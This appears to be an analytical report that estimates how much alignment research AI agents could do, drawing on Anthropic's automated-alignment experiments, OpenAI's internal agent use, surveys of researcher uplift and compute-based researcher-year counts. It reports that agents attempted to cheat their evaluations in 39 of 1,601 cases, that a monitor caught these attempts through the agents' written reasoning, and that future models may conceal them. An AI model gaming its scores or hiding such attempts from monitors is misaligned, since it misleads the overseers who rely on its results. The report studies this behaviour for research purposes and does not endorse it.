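| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

These methods transferred better than those from April. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods also reduced nearly all the failures in tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI converses with another to draw out bad behaviour.

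Transfer depended on which benchmarks the researchers chose. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

The training also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the study's check on general ability, which had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the paper describes the methods as preserving general capability, and the later version describes them as "largely preserving" it.

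The researchers also searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. None of these attempts became the reported method for any failure. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents tended to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning. It warns that future models may not do so.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

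The 28 human researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. A researcher had up to eight hours to write a detailed proposal for each idea, which the study's team then implemented and tested. The researchers could not try out a method or revise it after seeing its score, whereas each team of agents had about 150 rounds of testing and revision.

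The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

The size of the agents' lead on deception depends heavily on which results are compared. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human proposals. In the same announcement, Anthropic describes the agents' best method as 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap. The agents' lead is much smaller on this comparison, and the human who made that proposal never got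 to test it.

Choosing the highest of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

### A weaker model training a stronger one

The part of the August study closest to the freeze proposal used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, with its full alignment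 training, closed 72%.

This suggests that a model can do useful alignment work on a slightly stronger successor. The two models scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but a frozen model might have to help align a much stronger one.

The 65% also overstates how close the agent came to matching Anthropic's own training. The agent chose its training data by its score on this audit, whereas a commercial model's training must address many problems outside the ten. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not apply to alignment overall, and they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

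### Agents that settle on the same ideas

Copies of one model may all try the same thing. In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent on one team a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or weighting examples differently, and gave the other team no directions.

The team without directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially training the student on its own predictions. Its best method recovered somewhat less than 0.69 of the gap, a little under three times the human baseline, compared with 0.97 for the other team. A few words of human guidance for each agent appear to have made a large difference. But agents did worse with more detailed guidance that made them follow a fixed sequence of steps or choose from a prewritten list of specific ideas.

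*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that the outputs of AI researchers may be more correlated than those of humans because the AIs share weights, data and training processes. Human researchers also follow fashions, but they have different training and experience. If ten copies of an AI have the same idea, they count as ten researchers in a gross total, even though nine may add little.

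The August study also found that agents converged, but it did not find that this lowered their scores. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique. Chen and colleagues then tested three kinds of team on jailbreaks, running each kind seven times. One kind received no human ideas, another shared a single idea, and in the third each of the five agents started from a different idea. Starting from different ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. All three kinds ended with similar scores, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

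The August result has more evidence behind it, since the April comparison used only one team of each kind and luck could explain part of the difference. The problems also differed. Researchers had already published good methods for reducing jailbreaks, and all the August agents began by surveying the literature, so settling on a popular approach may have done little harm. It would probably do more harm on a problem where nobody yet knows which approach works.

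Additional hours on the same problem also became less productive. On average, the August teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a 72-billion-parameter model to reduce ten failures at once. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of their next 112 submissions improved on it. Those last 80 hours amount to 960 agent-hours, more than the entire April experiment used.

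### Why $22 and $4 are not comparable

The April figure of $22 an hour covers the agents' tokens and the computing power for their training experiments. The August figure of $4 an hour covers only inference, at the price Anthropic charges customers. The two studies also used different versions of Claude. If inference cost $4 an hour in April too, the training experiments accounted for about $18 of the $22.

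The cost of an agent-hour depends partly on the size of the experiments. In August, five agents worked for 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours, and tried about 160 methods. At half an hour of training each, the methods took about 80 chip-hours, or a third of a chip-hour per agent-hour. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, training adds roughly $1 per agent-hour and brings the total to roughly $5, not counting the chips used for scoring.

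In the week-long experiments on larger models, each agent had eight H100s to itself. At the same assumed price, the chips would add $24 an hour, bringing the total to $28. Training a commercial model such as Opus 4.8 more than 50 times would probably cost far more per agent-hour.

Neither the human rate of $150 an hour nor the agents' $4 includes experiments. On those rates alone, the agents look about 37 times cheaper. If a human researcher also used $18 an hour of computing power, the totals would be $168 for the human and $22 for the agents, making the agents only about 7.5 times cheaper. As experiments grow more expensive, the saving on labour matters less.

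A developer that owns its chips could run agents for less than the $4 customers pay. But like Clymer's electricity price, that lower cost leaves out what the developer could earn by using the chips for something else.

### What $100 million would buy

These prices give a gross count based on money instead of chips:

agent-years = budget ÷ (cost per agent-hour × 2,000)

The table shows the result for $100 million and a working year of 2,000 hours, using the unrounded April cost of $22.50 an hour ($18,000 divided by 800). The last two columns compare each workforce with the low and high baselines for the current field, assuming the developer spends the money within a year.

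| Type of labour | Cost per hour | Years of work | Multiple of 600 people | Multiple of 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher, without experiments | $150 | 330 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Agent with eight H100s (rough estimate) | $28 | 1,800 | 3 | 0.6 |
| April agent, with experiments | $22.50 | 2,200 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| August agent, without experiments | $4 | 12,500 | 21 | 4.2 |

$100 million is a small sum for a leading AI company. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 1% of that would buy 11,000 agent-years at the April price, assuming enough chips were available.

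A copy running nonstop for a year does 4.4 agent-years of work, so about 500 copies could supply the 2,200 agent-years and about 2,900 could supply the 12,500.

### Whether an agent-year is worth a researcher-year

In the August study, humans produced 30 ideas for seven failures, which works out to about four ideas and up to 34 hours of work per failure. Five agents worked for 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours, to match the best human idea for a failure. That is roughly as many hours as the humans spent on all their ideas for that failure.

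On this evidence, an agent-hour was worth roughly one human hour. But only the agents could test their methods. If the humans had been able to run experiments, they would probably have improved their ideas, and the agents would have taken longer to match them. Some participants may also have used less than the full eight hours.

Inference costs suggest a lower value. If Opus 4.8 costs about the same as Opus 4.7, $4 buys roughly 67,000 output tokens at the price implied by Apple's $300-a-day limit. That is about a fifth of the 340,000 tokens in Epoch AI's median estimate for an hour of human work. By that measure, the 12,500 agent-years equal about 2,500 researcher-years.

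This is probably because agents in these experiments spent much of their time waiting for models to train. A human would wait too, but could read or plan the next experiment in the meantime. Token counts measure how much text an agent produces, not how useful the text is, so they are only a rough check on the comparison of hours.

Both calculations apply only to tasks a computer can score. Anthropic chose the April problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and says the result does not show that its models are "general-purpose alignment scientists". The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, had mixed results in similar runs with four to six Claude agents. The team's LessWrong post, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes asking agents to gather evidence for an essay, with another AI model as the judge. The essay had barely changed after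 about 150 submissions, but the gross count would still have included every hour those agents worked.

In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum official score almost at once, which made the score useless. They then devised harder tests and used them to solve the problem the researchers had in mind. Agents may therefore need less help setting up a task than Anthropic's experiments suggest. The team repeated the run and saw much the same behaviour, but both runs used the same task.

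A large workforce would also need many suitable problems. The April project cost $18,000, so $100 million would pay for more than 5,500 projects of that size. Anthropic's two studies covered eleven problems in total. Someone would have to find thousands more worth solving and build reliable tests for each. In August, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark, and each failure needed several benchmarks.

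## Agents at work inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: hours run against research gained

Anthropic's two experiments gave agents problems that came with a score, but when AI companies use agents in everyday research, staff set the tasks and decide what to do with the results. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff. In a METR survey earlier that year, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These figures suggest that eight hours of an agent's running time add about as much value as 0.13 to 0.32 of a human workday. The ratio could be very different for a near-automation model.

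### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

The running time comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 agent-hours, and that the count includes agents that other agents start. For each person at work, 24.8 hours is about one copy running around the clock. Agents' total running time was below human working time before June, so the ratio of agent time to human time roughly tripled over the summer.

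Some OpenAI researchers use agents far more than others. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. The average must therefore have been at least $940 a day, or about $38 per agent-hour, compared with $4 of inference per agent-hour in Anthropic's August study. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

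OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by research activity, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on, through design, coding and experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Agents have taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

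Agents still needed a lot of steering. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

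Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they had more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that agents do worst will take up more of people's time. August may also have been unusual, since OpenAI had paused some training that summer after a security incident.

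### The research intern and the automated researcher

In the same post, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

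A near-automation model would probably fall between the intern and the automated researcher. The intern needs people to define its tasks, whereas a near-automation model could do some of the planning itself. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much supervision the automated researcher would need. This matters a great deal for a freeze, because the need for supervision limits how many copies a small human staff could use.

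### How much more people produce with AI

Running time measures how much work goes in, whereas researcher uplift is a person's output with AI divided by their output without it. A researcher with an uplift of 2 produces as much as two similar researchers without AI.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their uplift from AI. One of its three questions about value was how many people with the same skills but no AI an employer would need to replace the respondent, which is close to the definition of a researcher-equivalent. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. When METR asked about speed, the median was 3x.

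AI can save people a lot of time on work that has little value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but without AI the researcher might not have built it at all. A count of researcher-equivalents should therefore be based on the value of the work rather than the time saved.

The main weakness of the survey is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the 2026 survey. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who answered ten or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that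 both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Anthropic staff gave a higher median estimate of 4x for their productivity gain in March 2026. Greenblatt doubts that figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing.

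A randomised trial would avoid relying on people's impressions, but such trials have become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems METR had when it tried to repeat its trial. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably had the most to gain from AI, so the trial would have underestimated the uplift. Measurements of working time were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

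METR has since tried comparing people who use different models. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot did not measure how either model compares with having no AI, and it covered only one task, which a computer can easily score.

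### What eight times as much code implies

Uplift can also be estimated from output that a company can count, such as merged code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that this implies a researcher uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

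Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The formula assumes that code and other work can partly replace each other. Kwa also tried a more general model that allows different values for the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. The simple formula is the case where the elasticity is 1.

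| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift changes little with how well code substitutes for other work, because the amount of code is fixed at eight times the old level. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it as coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much, they then need AI to make each hour of coding much more productive, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

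The result is more sensitive to how much time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed half but was unsure. If the true share was a third, the simple formula gives an uplift of exactly 2, and any smaller share gives less.

The code may also be worth less than before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the uncertainty was large. Adjusting for this as well lowers the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08.

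Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate's biggest weakness is its assumption that people divide their time in the way that most helps research. They may write extra code because it has become easy or fun. One reader of Kwa's post on LessWrong described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

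Several published estimates measure how much faster a company's models are improving, which is not the same as how much more its researchers produce. Research also needs computing power, so doubling researchers' output would normally less than double the pace. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in research compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace. In the Redwood post, Greenblatt guessed that doubling it would take an uplift of about 5.

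*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 it published in September. If that figure refers to the overall pace of progress and AI is the only cause, the formula gives a researcher uplift of about 2.1. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, equivalent to an uplift of 1.3 to 1.6.

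Anthropic had also been cautious in August, when it publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

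METR's main measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. The lower estimate could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

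METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which implies a researcher uplift of about 2.7 on Greenblatt's formula. If the overall acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9, the uplift would be about 1.7. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half after counting the extra computing power that Anthropic would have given its faster researchers. That would put the uplift below 2.

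These conversions are rough, partly because the formula does not separate out the gains from larger training runs. Most fall between 1.7 and 2.7, close to Kwa's range and somewhat above the survey's.

The assessment's main weakness is that outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Alignment research has fewer such tasks, so alignment researchers may have gained less.

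### What an agent-workday adds

Suppose a research organisation has 1,000 staff who use agents as much as OpenAI's researchers did in August. Their agents run for 3,100 agent-workdays each day, which is as many hours as 3,100 extra people would work. If AI makes the staff's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, the gain equals the work of 400 to 1,000 extra people. Each agent-workday is therefore worth 0.13 to 0.32 of a human workday.

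The next table shows how the ratio changes with the estimate of uplift.

| Source of the uplift estimate | Researcher uplift | Extra workers per 1,000 staff | Value of an agent-workday, in human workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, lowest median | 1.4 | 400 | 0.13 |
| METR survey, highest median | 2 | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1,500 | 0.48 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate | 4 | 3,000 | 0.97 |

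The figures for running time and uplift come from different groups of people. OpenAI measured its own research staff, who have early access to its best models and can use enormous numbers of tokens. METR's respondents included many academics and PhD students, few of whom could spend $600 a day on AI. Kwa's estimate and the Anthropic survey cover a different company. OpenAI has not published an uplift figure that would allow the same calculation for a single group.

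METR also ran its survey earlier, in the spring, when OpenAI's agents still ran for less total time than its staff worked. Dividing the same gains by less than one agent-workday per person would give a ratio above 0.4 at the low end and above 1 at the high end. If uplift rose over the summer along with running time, the ratio of 0.13 to 0.32 is too low for August.

On the other hand, the survey answers may be too high. If respondents overstated their gains by 40 percentage points, as the developers in the 2025 trial did, the highest median would fall from 2 to 1.6 and the ratio from 0.32 to 0.19. The lowest median would fall to 1, which means no gain. Some of the uplift also comes from ordinary chatbot use, which OpenAI's count of agent time may not include.

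The ratio also subtracts the time people spend managing agents from what the agents contribute. If the 1,000 staff spend a quarter of each day writing instructions and checking results, they lose 250 workdays of their own research. The agents must replace those workdays before they add to the total, so they would be doing 650 to 1,250 workdays of useful work, and each agent-workday would be worth 0.21 to 0.40 of a human one.

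An hour of an agent's running time is usually worth less than an hour of a person's work, because agents repeat failed attempts, wait for experiments and produce work that nobody uses. One of the studies listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests.

### Whether the ratio would hold during a freeze

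At the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI's computing power could have supported a gross count of about 111,000 AI workers. If each were worth 0.13 to 0.32 of a human researcher, they would do the work of 14,000 to 36,000 researchers. But if the 600 people in the low baseline directed them all, each person would oversee 185 agent-workdays a day, about 60 times the average at OpenAI.

With agents like those of August 2026, people could not direct nearly that many. If each person could handle only 3.1 agent-workdays, the 600 people would direct 1,860 agent-workdays and gain the equivalent of 240 to 600 extra researchers. The rest of the computing power would add little until the agents needed less help. The limit can rise, however, since OpenAI's researchers went from about one agent-workday each to three in a few months.

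A near-automation model could produce more research per hour run because it would need less direction. Researchers today have limited attention to give their agents, so an agent that finishes its task or gets stuck at night may do nothing useful until morning. A model that could choose its next experiment and recover from its own mistakes would waste fewer of those hours. An agent-workday might then produce as much research as a human one, or more if the agents also worked faster than people.

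There was little sign in 2026 of AI standing in for researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the November assessment, METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic mainly by helping its researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

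## The estimates in one unit, and why they differ

Finnveden's plan has 15,000 researchers, Dean forecasts 300,000 copies, Clymer expected a million copies, and Epoch AI counted 7 million digital workers. These figures can't be compared directly because they count different things. In a year, Clymer's million copies would do far more work than any of the others, and Dean's 300,000 copies would do more than Epoch AI's 7 million workers.

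A gross researcher-year here means 2,000 hours of AI work, counting each hour as equal to a human hour. A copy that runs nonstop at human speed works 8,760 hours a year, or 4.4 researcher-years. This is more than the factor of three in the daily comparisons because people also take weekends and holidays off. Epoch AI divides one day's tokens by one day's work, so each of its digital workers in effect works eight hours a day, 365 days a year, which comes to 2,920 hours, or about 1.5 researcher-years.

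### Converting each case

In each line, the last step divides the total hours by 2,000.

- Clymer, for 2050: 1 million copies × 100 times human speed × 8,760 hours = 876 billion hours, or 438 million researcher-years.
- Finnveden: 23 million tokens a second ÷ 100 tokens per researcher-second × 8,760 hours = 2 billion hours, or 1 million researcher-years.
- Dean, for early 2027: 300,000 copies × 20 times human speed × 8,760 hours = 53 billion hours, or 26 million researcher-years.
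- Epoch AI: 7 million workers × 8 hours × 365 days = 20 billion hours, or 10 million researcher-years.
- Anthropic's experiments: $100 million ÷ $22.50 an hour = 4.4 million hours, or 2,200 researcher-years. At $4 an hour, it is 25 million hours, or 12,500 researcher-years.
- OpenAI's own agents: 1,000 staff × 2,000 hours × 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday = 6.2 million hours, or 3,100 researcher-years.

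Finnveden's line uses the corrected arithmetic, while his published figures come to about 330,000 researcher-years. Dean's line uses a speed rounded from 17 to 20 times human, and using 17 would give about 23 million. The 1,000 is an assumption, because OpenAI doesn't say how many people its research organisation employs, and the result changes in proportion to that number.

| Estimate | Date | Hardware | Computing power or budget | Needed per research-hour | Speed relative to a human | Researcher-years per year | Multiple of 600 people | Multiple of 3,000 people |
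|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | 2022, for 2050 | Forecast | 10²⁵ FLOP per second (5 billion H100-equivalents) | 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 100 | 438 million | 730,000 | 146,000 |
| Finnveden, corrected | 2023 | Existing chips, hypothetical model | 10²¹ FLOP per second (500,000 H100-equivalents) | 360,000 tokens | 5 | 1 million | 1,700 | 340 |
| Dean | 2025, for early 2027 | Forecast | 400,000 H100-equivalents | 41,000 tokens | 20 | 26 million | 44,000 | 8,800 |
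| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Existing | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 340,000 tokens | Not given | 10 million | 17,000 | 3,400 |
| Anthropic, with experiments | April 2026 | Existing | $100 million | $22.50 | 1 (assumed) | 2,200 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, without experiments | August 2026 | Existing | $100 million | $4 | 1 (assumed) | 12,500 | 21 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Existing | Not given | At least $38 | 1 (assumed) | 3,100 | 5.2 | 1 |

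The H100-equivalents for Clymer and Finnveden assume 8-bit arithmetic at the chips' full rated speed.

The first four rows estimate how much work a set of chips could do. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 400,000 to 300 million workers converts to 580,000 to 440 million researcher-years. The other three estimates fall within that range, though Clymer's barely does.

The estimates in the last three rows are thousands of times smaller, mainly because they start from a modest budget or from the number of agents that staff ran. At Anthropic's two hourly prices, the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would buy 1.1 million to 6.3 million researcher-years, similar to the estimates based on chips.

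The OpenAI row is also going out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measured the researchers' agent use at customer prices. In August, the 90th percentile was a little over $7,000 a day. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports on OpenAI's November update. By then, the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

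If running time had also doubled every month, it would have grown from 3.1 agent-workdays in mid-August to about 25 by mid-November, and the row would show 25,000 researcher-years. Running time has probably grown more slowly than spending, since some of the extra spending may have gone to more expensive models.

### Three estimates with nearly the same number of chips

Finnveden, Dean and Epoch AI all assume 400,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, yet their results range from 1 million to 26 million researcher-years. Almost all of the difference comes from their figures for how many tokens each chip produces and how many tokens an hour of research takes.

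| Estimate | Tokens per second from each H100-equivalent | Tokens per research-hour | Researcher-years per H100-equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | Not used | Not used | 0.09 |
| Finnveden | 46 | 360,000 | 2 |
| Epoch AI | 460 | 340,000 | 21 |
| Dean | 170 | 41,000 | 66 |

Finnveden and Epoch AI nearly agree on the tokens per research-hour. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate produce ten times as many tokens because GPT-5 is a much smaller model than the one Finnveden assumed. The difference would be larger, but Epoch AI's chips reach only about 12% of their rated speed, while Finnveden assumed 50%.

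Dean also assumes a very large model, with 10 trillion parameters, so each chip produces fewer tokens than in Epoch AI's estimate. Dean's result is still three times as high because an hour of work in Dean's estimate takes about an eighth as many tokens.

Clymer's forecast has the lowest output per chip but the highest total, because it assumes 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times as many as the world had at the end of 2025. With Epoch AI's 480,000 H100-equivalents, Clymer's other assumptions would support only about 42,000 researcher-years.

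Epoch AI found in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. At that rate, the world would have Clymer's 5 billion by about 2030, two decades early, but growth is unlikely to stay that fast for that long. Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in AI chip production from 65% a year to about 25% after 2027.

### How many tokens an hour of research takes

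The published figures range from 30,000 to 1 million tokens an hour. The two lowest are based on the speed of human thought, which Dean puts at 600 words a minute and Epoch AI at 380. Dean's rate would give 48,000 tokens an hour, but rounding the copies' speed up to 20 times human speed lowers the figure to 41,000.

Research is closer to METR's software tasks, so Epoch AI's range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens for those tasks is a better guide. Dean's estimate of 26 million researcher-years is therefore probably too high. At 340,000 tokens an hour, Dean's copies would do about 3.2 million researcher-years of work.

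Clymer's estimate has no token count, but the others can be converted to its unit. A model the size of GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

| Basis | Tokens per research-hour | Tokens per second of research | FLOP per second on a GPT-5-sized model | Clymer's 10¹⁷ is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human thought, Epoch AI | 30,000 | 8 | 8 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹² | 20,000 to 120,000 |
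| Human thought, Dean | 41,000 | 11.5 | 1.2 × 10¹² to 7 × 10¹² | 14,000 to 87,000 |
| METR tasks, low end | 100,000 | 28 | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹³ | 6,000 to 36,000 |
| Finnveden's guess | 360,000 | 100 | 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹³ | 1,700 to 10,000 |
| METR tasks, high end | 1 million | 278 | 3 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 600 to 3,600 |

At Finnveden's rate, which is close to Epoch AI's median, the gap is three to four orders of magnitude. But Clymer's 10¹⁷ was meant for an AI that could transform the economy, and GPT-5 could not do a researcher's job. A model close to automating that job may be much larger. Finnveden's 11-trillion-parameter model would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each second of research, or 4.4 × 10¹⁵ after allowing for chips that run at half speed. Clymer's figure is only about 20 to 50 times higher.

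Real research may also take more tokens than METR's tasks. A commenter on Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* cited a leading coding system that used a median of 2.6 million tokens per software patch, and 11.8 million at the 90th percentile. If such a patch takes a person an hour, the median is more than seven times Finnveden's figure. The system's count may include the code it read, whereas Epoch AI's figures cover only output. If a model reads eight tokens for every one it writes, counting both gives nine times as many tokens as counting output alone.

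The cost of OpenAI's agents also suggests a higher figure. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, Epoch AI's median hour of work costs $3.40. OpenAI's agents used at least $38 of inference per hour of running time in August 2026. Newer models cost more, and the $38 includes input tokens, but these seem unlikely to explain the whole elevenfold difference.

No single figure fits every research task, because agents succeed much more often at some than at others. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. If every attempt uses the same resources and has the same chance of success, a finished task takes an average of 1.3 attempts at a 79% success rate and four at 25%. But if an agent fails because it lacks the ability, further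 attempts may not help.

### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI's count is a good starting case because it describes chips and a model that existed. To produce 19 trillion tokens a day from 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-5 must use about 530 billion FLOP per token, which implies about 260 billion parameters. At 340,000 tokens per research-hour, the 480,000 H100-equivalents do 10 million researcher-years of work a year. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

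| Input | Range | Researcher-years per year | Effect | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per second of research | 10¹⁷ FLOP (Clymer) to 5 × 10¹³ (starting case) | 5,100 to 10 million | 2,000-fold | Fact |
| Chips included | 66,000 (6% of OpenAI's) to 20 million (the world's, end of 2025) | 1.4 million to 425 million | 300-fold | Definition |
| Parameters used for each token | 10 trillion to 50 billion | 270,000 to 54 million | 200-fold | Fact |
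| Length of context | 128,000 to 8,000 tokens | 1.4 million to 56 million | 40-fold | Fact |
| Tokens per research-hour | 1 million to 30,000 | 3.5 million to 116 million | 33-fold | Fact |
| Speed of each copy | 1,350 to 45 tokens a second | 700,000 to 10 million | 15-fold | Developer's choice |
| Share of the chips' rated speed | 5% to 30% | 4.2 million to 25 million | 6-fold | Fact |
| Hours of running time per year | 2,000 to 8,760 | 2.3 million to 10 million | 4.4-fold | Definition |

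Some of the inputs overlap, so their effects should not all be multiplied together. The computation per second of research is the number of tokens per second times the computation per token, so the first row combines uncertainty about model size and tokens. Long contexts are also one reason that chips fall short of their rated speed. Epoch AI notes that its method would treat long contexts as a lower rate of chip use, and that a more detailed model would count memory bandwidth directly, as Dean's does.

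The context-length range is rougher than the others because it comes from Epoch AI's later figures for a different model, Kimi K2.6. The speed range uses Dean's trade-off, in which most of the loss comes at the highest speeds, and it leaves out communication delays between chips.

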